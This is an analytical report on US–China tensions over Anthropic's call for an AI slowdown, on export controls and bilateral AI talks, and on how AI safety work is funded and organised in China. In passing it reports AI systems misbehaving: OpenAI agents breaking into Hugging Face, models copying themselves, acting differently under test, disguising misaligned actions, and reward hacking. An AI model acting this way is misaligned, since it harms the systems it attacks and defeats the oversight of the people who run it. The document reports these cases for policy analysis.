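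Anthropic also wants China to have fewer chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on competition in 2028, Anthropic said that better enforcement of export controls and action against distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company refuses to sell its services to firms under Chinese control, and Amodei has said that no other frontier AI company does the same. So when Anthropic says it would like the whole industry to slow down, a developer in Beijing already knows it as the company that won't sell to Chinese firms and wants Washington to cut off their chips.

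Amodei's plan would also let companies in democracies agree on standards before anyone consulted China. The evaluators he suggested, such as METR, are American, and few governments would want a foreign organisation's staff working inside their leading AI companies. Beijing relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed embedded evaluators of its own.

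Some Americans also distrust calls to slow down. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not want the industry to police itself. When Amodei published a sequel in November, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that incumbents would write the rules for frontier companies and shut out everybody else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Chinese version of the complaint has more force because Chinese companies, unlike Le Pogam's, face restrictions on buying advanced chips.

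### What a slowdown would do to a four-month gap

A simple calculation helps explain why both sides care so much about who slows down. Suppose a rival is four months of progress behind the leader, and each normally makes one month of progress per month. The table shows what happens if one or both drop to half speed.

| Who slows to half speed | Rival reaches the leader's present level | Rival draws level with the leader |
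|---|---|---|
| Nobody | After 4 months | Never |
| Both | After 8 months | Never |
| Only the leader | After 4 months | After 8 months |

In the last case, the leader makes four months of progress in eight months. The rival makes eight, enough to cover both the original gap and the leader's new progress.

A leader that slows down alone gains extra time equal to its lead, however sharply it slows. If a leader with a four-month lead drops to half speed, its rival catches up after eight months. The leader has done four months' work in that time, so it has gained four extra months for safety. If it drops to three-quarters speed, the rival catches up after 16 months, during which the leader does 12 months' work, and the gain is again four months. If it stops completely, the rival catches up after four months. Amodei meant this when he wrote that the lead limits pacing.

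He wanted an extra year or two. His November essay put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which would allow an extra year at most. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to lock in would allow the full one to two years. Anthropic's support for export controls is therefore consistent with its wish to slow down, but the plan would work best if China fell further behind, which is roughly what Global Times accused the company of wanting.

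A joint slowdown would double the time China needs to reach the current American level, from four months to eight. If that level includes the ability to break into banks and power stations, China would spend twice as long exposed to hacking tools it cannot match. In return, researchers everywhere would have twice as long to learn how to control each new generation of models. The more likely and imminent someone thinks loss of control is, the better that trade looks. Distrust of Anthropic and doubts about loss of control therefore reinforce each other.

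Export controls could also produce the outcome in the second row of the table without China's agreement. If a shortage of chips held Chinese companies to half speed, American companies could halve their own speed and stay four months ahead.

The calculation assumes that progress comes in equal monthly steps, that both sides normally move at the same speed, and that the rival does not depend on the leader. The last assumption is doubtful because Chinese laboratories learn from American papers and products. They would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did, so a leader that slowed alone might keep its lead longer than eight months. Recursive self-improvement would undermine the first assumption, because a four-month lead would then represent a growing difference in ability.

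### Whether Anthropic's motives matter

Commercial interest doesn't show that the fear is insincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. Turning away Chinese customers presumably costs the company money. Some of its staff have also made personal sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested.

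By the end of November Anthropic had also slowed down a little. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

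A Chinese sceptic would have reason to object to this delay too. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). That doesn't prove that the delay was a marketing exercise, since investors may simply have liked the company's caution, but it can't have looked like much of a sacrifice to observers in Shanghai. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so American companies as a group had evidently not slowed down.

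A warning can be true no matter who profits from it. The Hugging Face attack is also well documented outside Anthropic, including by OpenAI, which had every reason to wish it had not happened.

Motives matter more in judging a proposed remedy than in judging the risk. An official in Beijing could accept everything Amodei wrote about misaligned agents and still reject a plan under which Anthropic helps set the limits and China stays behind.

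Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks this is close to Beijing's actual position. She said on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She argued that people who heard only the dismissive replies missed how much AI regulation Beijing was already planning. The release of TC260's framework during the dispute supports her view.

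Schaefer also discussed why some safety requests sound like commercial ones in Beijing. About 70% of the models on Hugging Face that developers have adapted from existing ones now start from a Chinese model. A rule against open-weight releases would therefore reduce China's influence as well as make some kinds of misuse harder. China has also begun to argue that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trade practice. Schaefer thought a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights, but China's handling of Covid-19 suggested to her that it would shut other countries out rather than tell them what had happened.

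### How Chinese technologists came to see Anthropic as hostile

ChinaTalk's writer describes talking with a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer. The man had worked around AI for years and read the research. The writer explained that Amodei believes in liberal democracy, expects AI to multiply national power, and concludes that democracies must stay ahead and deny China chips. The attendee was baffled and found it hard to believe that this was the full explanation.

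The writer says political analysts in Beijing have a similar difficulty. They study American companies' balance sheets and opinion polls to find out what executives really want, and many expect to find a coordinated plot against China. They often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly they argue over them. Such an analyst would see Altman and Musk endorse Amodei's essay and conclude that the three competitors had formed a cartel, although Musk and Altman had been fighting each other for years.

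Until recently, Chinese engineers thought that they and their American counterparts shared a practical attitude to business and great hopes for technology. They are now discovering that some of those Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War, and ChinaTalk describes the engineers' response as furious and increasingly radical. When Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek attacked Anthropic in his September post, commenters overwhelmingly took his side. Some called the company "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism that he had repeated for too long.

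People who comment on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, and some were probably showing off. But the technology outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned newspaper Yicai also covered the post sympathetically. The reaction is a problem for anyone who hopes that warnings will spread from one research community to the other, because these readers follow American AI more closely than almost anyone else in China. If they believe that Anthropic warns of danger only to hurt China, each new warning it issues may make them more suspicious.

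Amodei sees no contradiction between fearing a race and supporting export controls. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were nearly even, it would be rational for each to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would stop them. On this view, a large American lead makes a race less dangerous because the leader has room to be careful. The reasoning is coherent, but China could accept it only if it trusted the leader to use its lead to be careful rather than to get further ahead. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming lead, and why anyone assumes that Americans could still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

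### The same argument in Washington

President Trump rejected a slowdown for much the same reason as Beijing. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that he said the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". His administration argued that America could not slow down because China wasn't slowing down. Liu justified his work at DeepSeek in the same way.

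In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Leavy sided with Trump. Global Times had just described the same plan as an attack on China. Each could be right about the slowdown it feared, because the word "pacing" alone doesn't specify whether China would be held back too. If only Americans slow down, China catches up, as in the last row of the table. If export controls also hold China back, it stays behind.

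US Congressman Greg Casar said in November that the plan did not go far enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Qian found that many people in Washington who accept the idea of pacing want a larger US lead first. Several told her that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is psychological, because Americans keep finding new reasons to believe that China is about to catch up. One popular claim is that surveillance gives China a great advantage in data, although only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another.

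Her account gives the Chinese critics some support. If no lead is ever large enough, Americans will keep asking for controls and never begin to slow down. Her account also suggests that Americans are acting out of anxiety rather than a plan to dominate, though the difference may not matter much to a Beijing company that can't buy chips.

### Talks between the two governments

While newspapers traded accusations, the two governments were slowly opening talks. Trump and Xi agreed to set up a Board of Trade when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but they made specific commitments on AI only at their September summit in Washington, less than two weeks after the dispute over Amodei's essay. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange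 in November.

The White House announced that Trump and China's leader had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". But China's statement kept "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported.

The incident channel is the part most relevant to loss of control. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gave the example of AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Either government would struggle to convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A hotline might help, but Stephen Wu, an investor, pointed out that its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Beijing might also be reluctant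 to call if Schaefer is right about how it would behave in a crisis.

Three days before Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, Washington tightened its export controls with a rule that took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says it was meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that the US might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

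In Shenzhen, Xi asked for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told the wider summit that AI was almost entirely positive and that he opposed any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi's request did not commit China to slowing anything down, though the two speeches alone would suggest that China was the country worried about losing control. It also suited Xi to appear the more responsible leader.

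The clearest result concerned weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Trump announced "joint guardrails", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails", but it is unclear from either term what companies would have to do. The agreement about weapons also does not limit how fast laboratories can train models.

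Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump was willing to talk partly because he was confident in the American lead. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei welcomed the incident hotline and again asked Washington to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also wanted limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His offer to China therefore still combined the two things that had angered its critics in September. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

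## Money, careers and public debate on AI safety in China

In October 2026 ChinaTalk argued that a lack of money, more than any ideology, holds back AI safety work in China. An engineer in Beijing who concluded, independently of Amodei, that AI might escape human control would still find almost nobody willing to pay for work on the problem. The writer had lived in Beijing and met talented people who would have loved to do such work full-time. A few could get an underfunded doctoral place or one of a handful of posts, but the rest would eventually need a "real" job. People with the same worry in San Francisco, Washington or London can make a very well-paid career of it.

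### Why private money rarely reaches the field

According to The Cognitive Revolution, much of the Western AI safety field began when a few people with unusual ideas persuaded a rich donor to support them for years. China also has plenty of rich people, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field, according to ChinaTalk. But much less wealth goes to charities of any kind in China than in the West.

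| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Their combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| Charitable donations in 2023 | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |

American billionaires have about four times as much money as Chinese billionaires, but American charities receive about 27 times as much as Chinese charities. ChinaTalk attributes this gap partly to scandal and partly to law. Chinese charities grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and corruption cases soon damaged public trust in them. The 2016 Charity Law gave them a clearer legal status, but also made them register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Beijing wanted private money for schools, health care and poverty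 relief, without letting donors set a political agenda.

Another law from the same year requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk.

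ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250–600 million a year (it gives no separate figure for Britain) and says that independent groups in China have "basically no money". EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cautions that total donations don't show how much reaches independent researchers. But if Chinese donors gave AI safety the same share of their donations as the Western estimate is of all American giving, it would get roughly $9–23 million a year. The independent field would therefore be very small even if Chinese donors cared about AI safety as much as Western ones do.

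### CnAISDA and the state institutions

Britain also spends public money on the problem through its AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities and does its own research. CnAISDA, which China presents as the institute's counterpart, does much less.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines CnAISDA four months after its launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA's main purpose was to represent China in talks abroad, along with advising the government, and it did not test models. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently been competing to become China's institute, and forming a network meant the government did not have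 to choose one. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its listed telephone number and address were Tsinghua's, and according to ChinaTalk it has no budget or staff of its own.

A year later, in July 2026, it organised a private meeting on testing and standards for frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Experts at such a meeting can't make companies test their models, even if they agree on how the tests should be done.

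Some members can do more on their own than CnAISDA does. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), Elmgren and Guest judged CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy capable of technical research, standards work and international cooperation. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in 2026 CAICT invited companies to submit models for safety assessment and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. But none of these institutions works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy also train models, so their safety researchers compete for money with colleagues working on capability.

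Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which ChinaTalk calls arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, a police research institute and a state centre for security testing. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. TC260's priorities for the year included agent safety, companion chatbots and data protection. A young person worried about superintelligence is unlikely to get one of the working group's few seats.

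### Concordia AI, the universities and ByteDance

Concordia AI is probably the closest Chinese equivalent to the small Western organisations that work almost entirely on AI safety. Brian Tse founded it as a social enterprise. It tests models, counts safety papers and hosts a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The forum's speakers in 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia can therefore present evidence to influential people, but it has no power to make them act on it.

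Most other specialists work in universities and state research institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, for instance, leads a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment" (keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions) with two universities, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, according to its Chinese news page. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch and could find no English coverage of it. The speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two well-known centres for safety researchers. They hoped to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing.

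The hub may make it easier to enter the field, but those who enter through a university have academic careers to protect. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues sat at lunch comparing their "p(doom)", or personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The professor said no and asked, "Do Americans do that?" He also considered *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about superintelligence, "too political". A researcher at a small American non-profit can spend years on an idea that neither the US government nor any leading laboratory considers important. ChinaTalk argues that this freedom is harder to reproduce in a system where the state decides what matters.

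Companies may start to offer another career path in AI safety. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, began recruiting 10 people for a new Alignment and Preparedness team in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. A state-backed newspaper called Seed the first leading Chinese laboratory to set up such a division. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to what its model developers get. If it keeps that promise while chips are scarce, it will be giving safety work computing power that it could have used to develop models.

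### What the compliance market pays for

A Chinese graduate can already earn a living from AI anquan (safety or security) by helping companies register their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). When a ChinaTalk writer posed as a student entrepreneur on the shopping site Taobao, sellers quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle the application for a generative AI service. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days and give a full refund if the regulator rejected the application.

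That customer is paying for approval from the CAC, which mostly checks political and social content. Also testing whether an agent obeys an order to stop would add to the cost without improving the chance of approval. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements increasingly built into the country's technical standards for generative AI. A person who spends two years compiling questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen will learn little about detecting a model that conceals its actions.

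Larger firms offer a wider range of services. RealAI sells adversarial testing and monitoring, and it also works on interpretability and loss of control. Zhipu has said that it used NetEase, an internet company, to check a model for dangerous capabilities before release. BotSmart, by contrast, advertises "ideological alignment" testing. RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had, so the demand for its more ambitious services is unknown. China is drafting a mandatory standard for agents. If it required shutdown tests, the market could change quickly, because firms that already sell compliance services would have an obvious reason to sell those tests too.

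### Who can object in public

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026), published in the American outlet Lawfare, that there is little public pressure because of "control, not consent".

One of her examples is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would extend state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles that asked the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. People can complain about scams or lost jobs, but the state has closed most independent groups that might turn such complaints into a campaign.

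In the United States, parents sue chatbot companies, unions oppose workplace monitoring and environmental groups fight data centres. Few of them are worried about superintelligence, but their disputes give lawyers, reporters and politicians practice in challenging AI companies. Someone who fears loss of control can turn to the same lawyers, reporters and politicians for help. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the press reported his warning and a senator or congressman could take it up. A DeepSeek engineer who resigned with a similar warning would have no campaign group or opposition politician to turn to.

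Accidents are also easier to keep quiet in China. Alex Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Since 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents. Zhipu used to publish a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. A Chinese version of the Hugging Face attack might therefore alarm regulators, while the engineers and students whose opinions it could change might never hear about it.

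Legal scholars have more freedom than campaigners to push for AI regulation. In spring 2026, a group at Nanjing University became the third to propose a comprehensive AI law, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Such a group can suggest wording to officials, but it does so without the backing of voters.

### Are people simply less worried?

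Censorship explains why people say little about surveillance better than why they say little about loss of control. None of the critics in Wang's article got into trouble for saying that AI might escape its operators' control. People's Daily printed Zeng Yi's argument for slowing down, and Concordia publishes loss-of-control scores in Chinese on the open internet, apparently without difficulty. Officials would probably be much less tolerant of a group that organised a protest outside DeepSeek.

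The funding explanation is also incomplete. Alibaba could hire a hundred safety researchers without needing permission to run a charity, and ByteDance has started to hire some. About a tenth of Chinese donations, around $2 billion a year, already goes to scientific research, so a worried billionaire could pay for a university laboratory without challenging the Party. If ChinaTalk is right that one or two such donors would be enough, their absence needs explaining. Potential donors may be waiting for a signal from the government, or they may just not be very worried.

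AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank that assesses AI risks acknowledged that AGI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. More donations would not by themselves change that judgement.

The shortage of money for safety research may be an indirect cause of the lower concern about loss of control in China, as well as a reason why concerned people achieve little. Western donors paid people to study loss of control when most computer scientists thought it was science fiction, and the resulting research later persuaded some of the doubters. If nobody in China could pay for equivalent work, fewer Chinese scientists would have heard the arguments from a colleague. The shortage seems to explain the small number of specialists much better than it explains the priorities of rich companies.

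### More research, and a route to the leadership

Technical research has grown quickly despite these obstacles. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in Concordia's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

Many of the Chinese papers deal directly with loss of control. In one from 2024, researchers claimed that AI systems could already copy themselves, and in another, from 2025, they studied models that behave differently when they recognise a test. More recent papers describe agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety, or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate ones. According to Colville, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task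 as intended, is an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. So at least some engineers at a leading Chinese company have a good understanding of the problem, which is much the same one that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

The research has not yet made models noticeably easier to control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that protection against misuse was improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Its tests also cover American models, so the stagnation is not unique to China.

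Senior scientists also have access to government that most American campaigners lack. Xi sent Andrew Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Zeng Yi sits on a national committee for AI governance. In 2021 a government advisory committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to always be under human control. Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai in 2026. The phrase is too general to prove that he got it from Xue, but Singer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people around CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

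Access to the leadership may achieve more than a public campaign. The 2023 open letter got enormous publicity, but no laboratory paused because of it, whereas Chinese regulators held back chatbots for months that same year. A few trusted professors who persuaded the leadership that loss of control was urgent could presumably get a binding test much faster than American activists could get one through Congress. By June 2025, however, Singer and colleagues had found no sign that the professors' access had produced strict safety testing of Chinese models. That access also depends on staying in favour. The authorities suspended the account of Lao Dongyan, who was also a Tsinghua professor.
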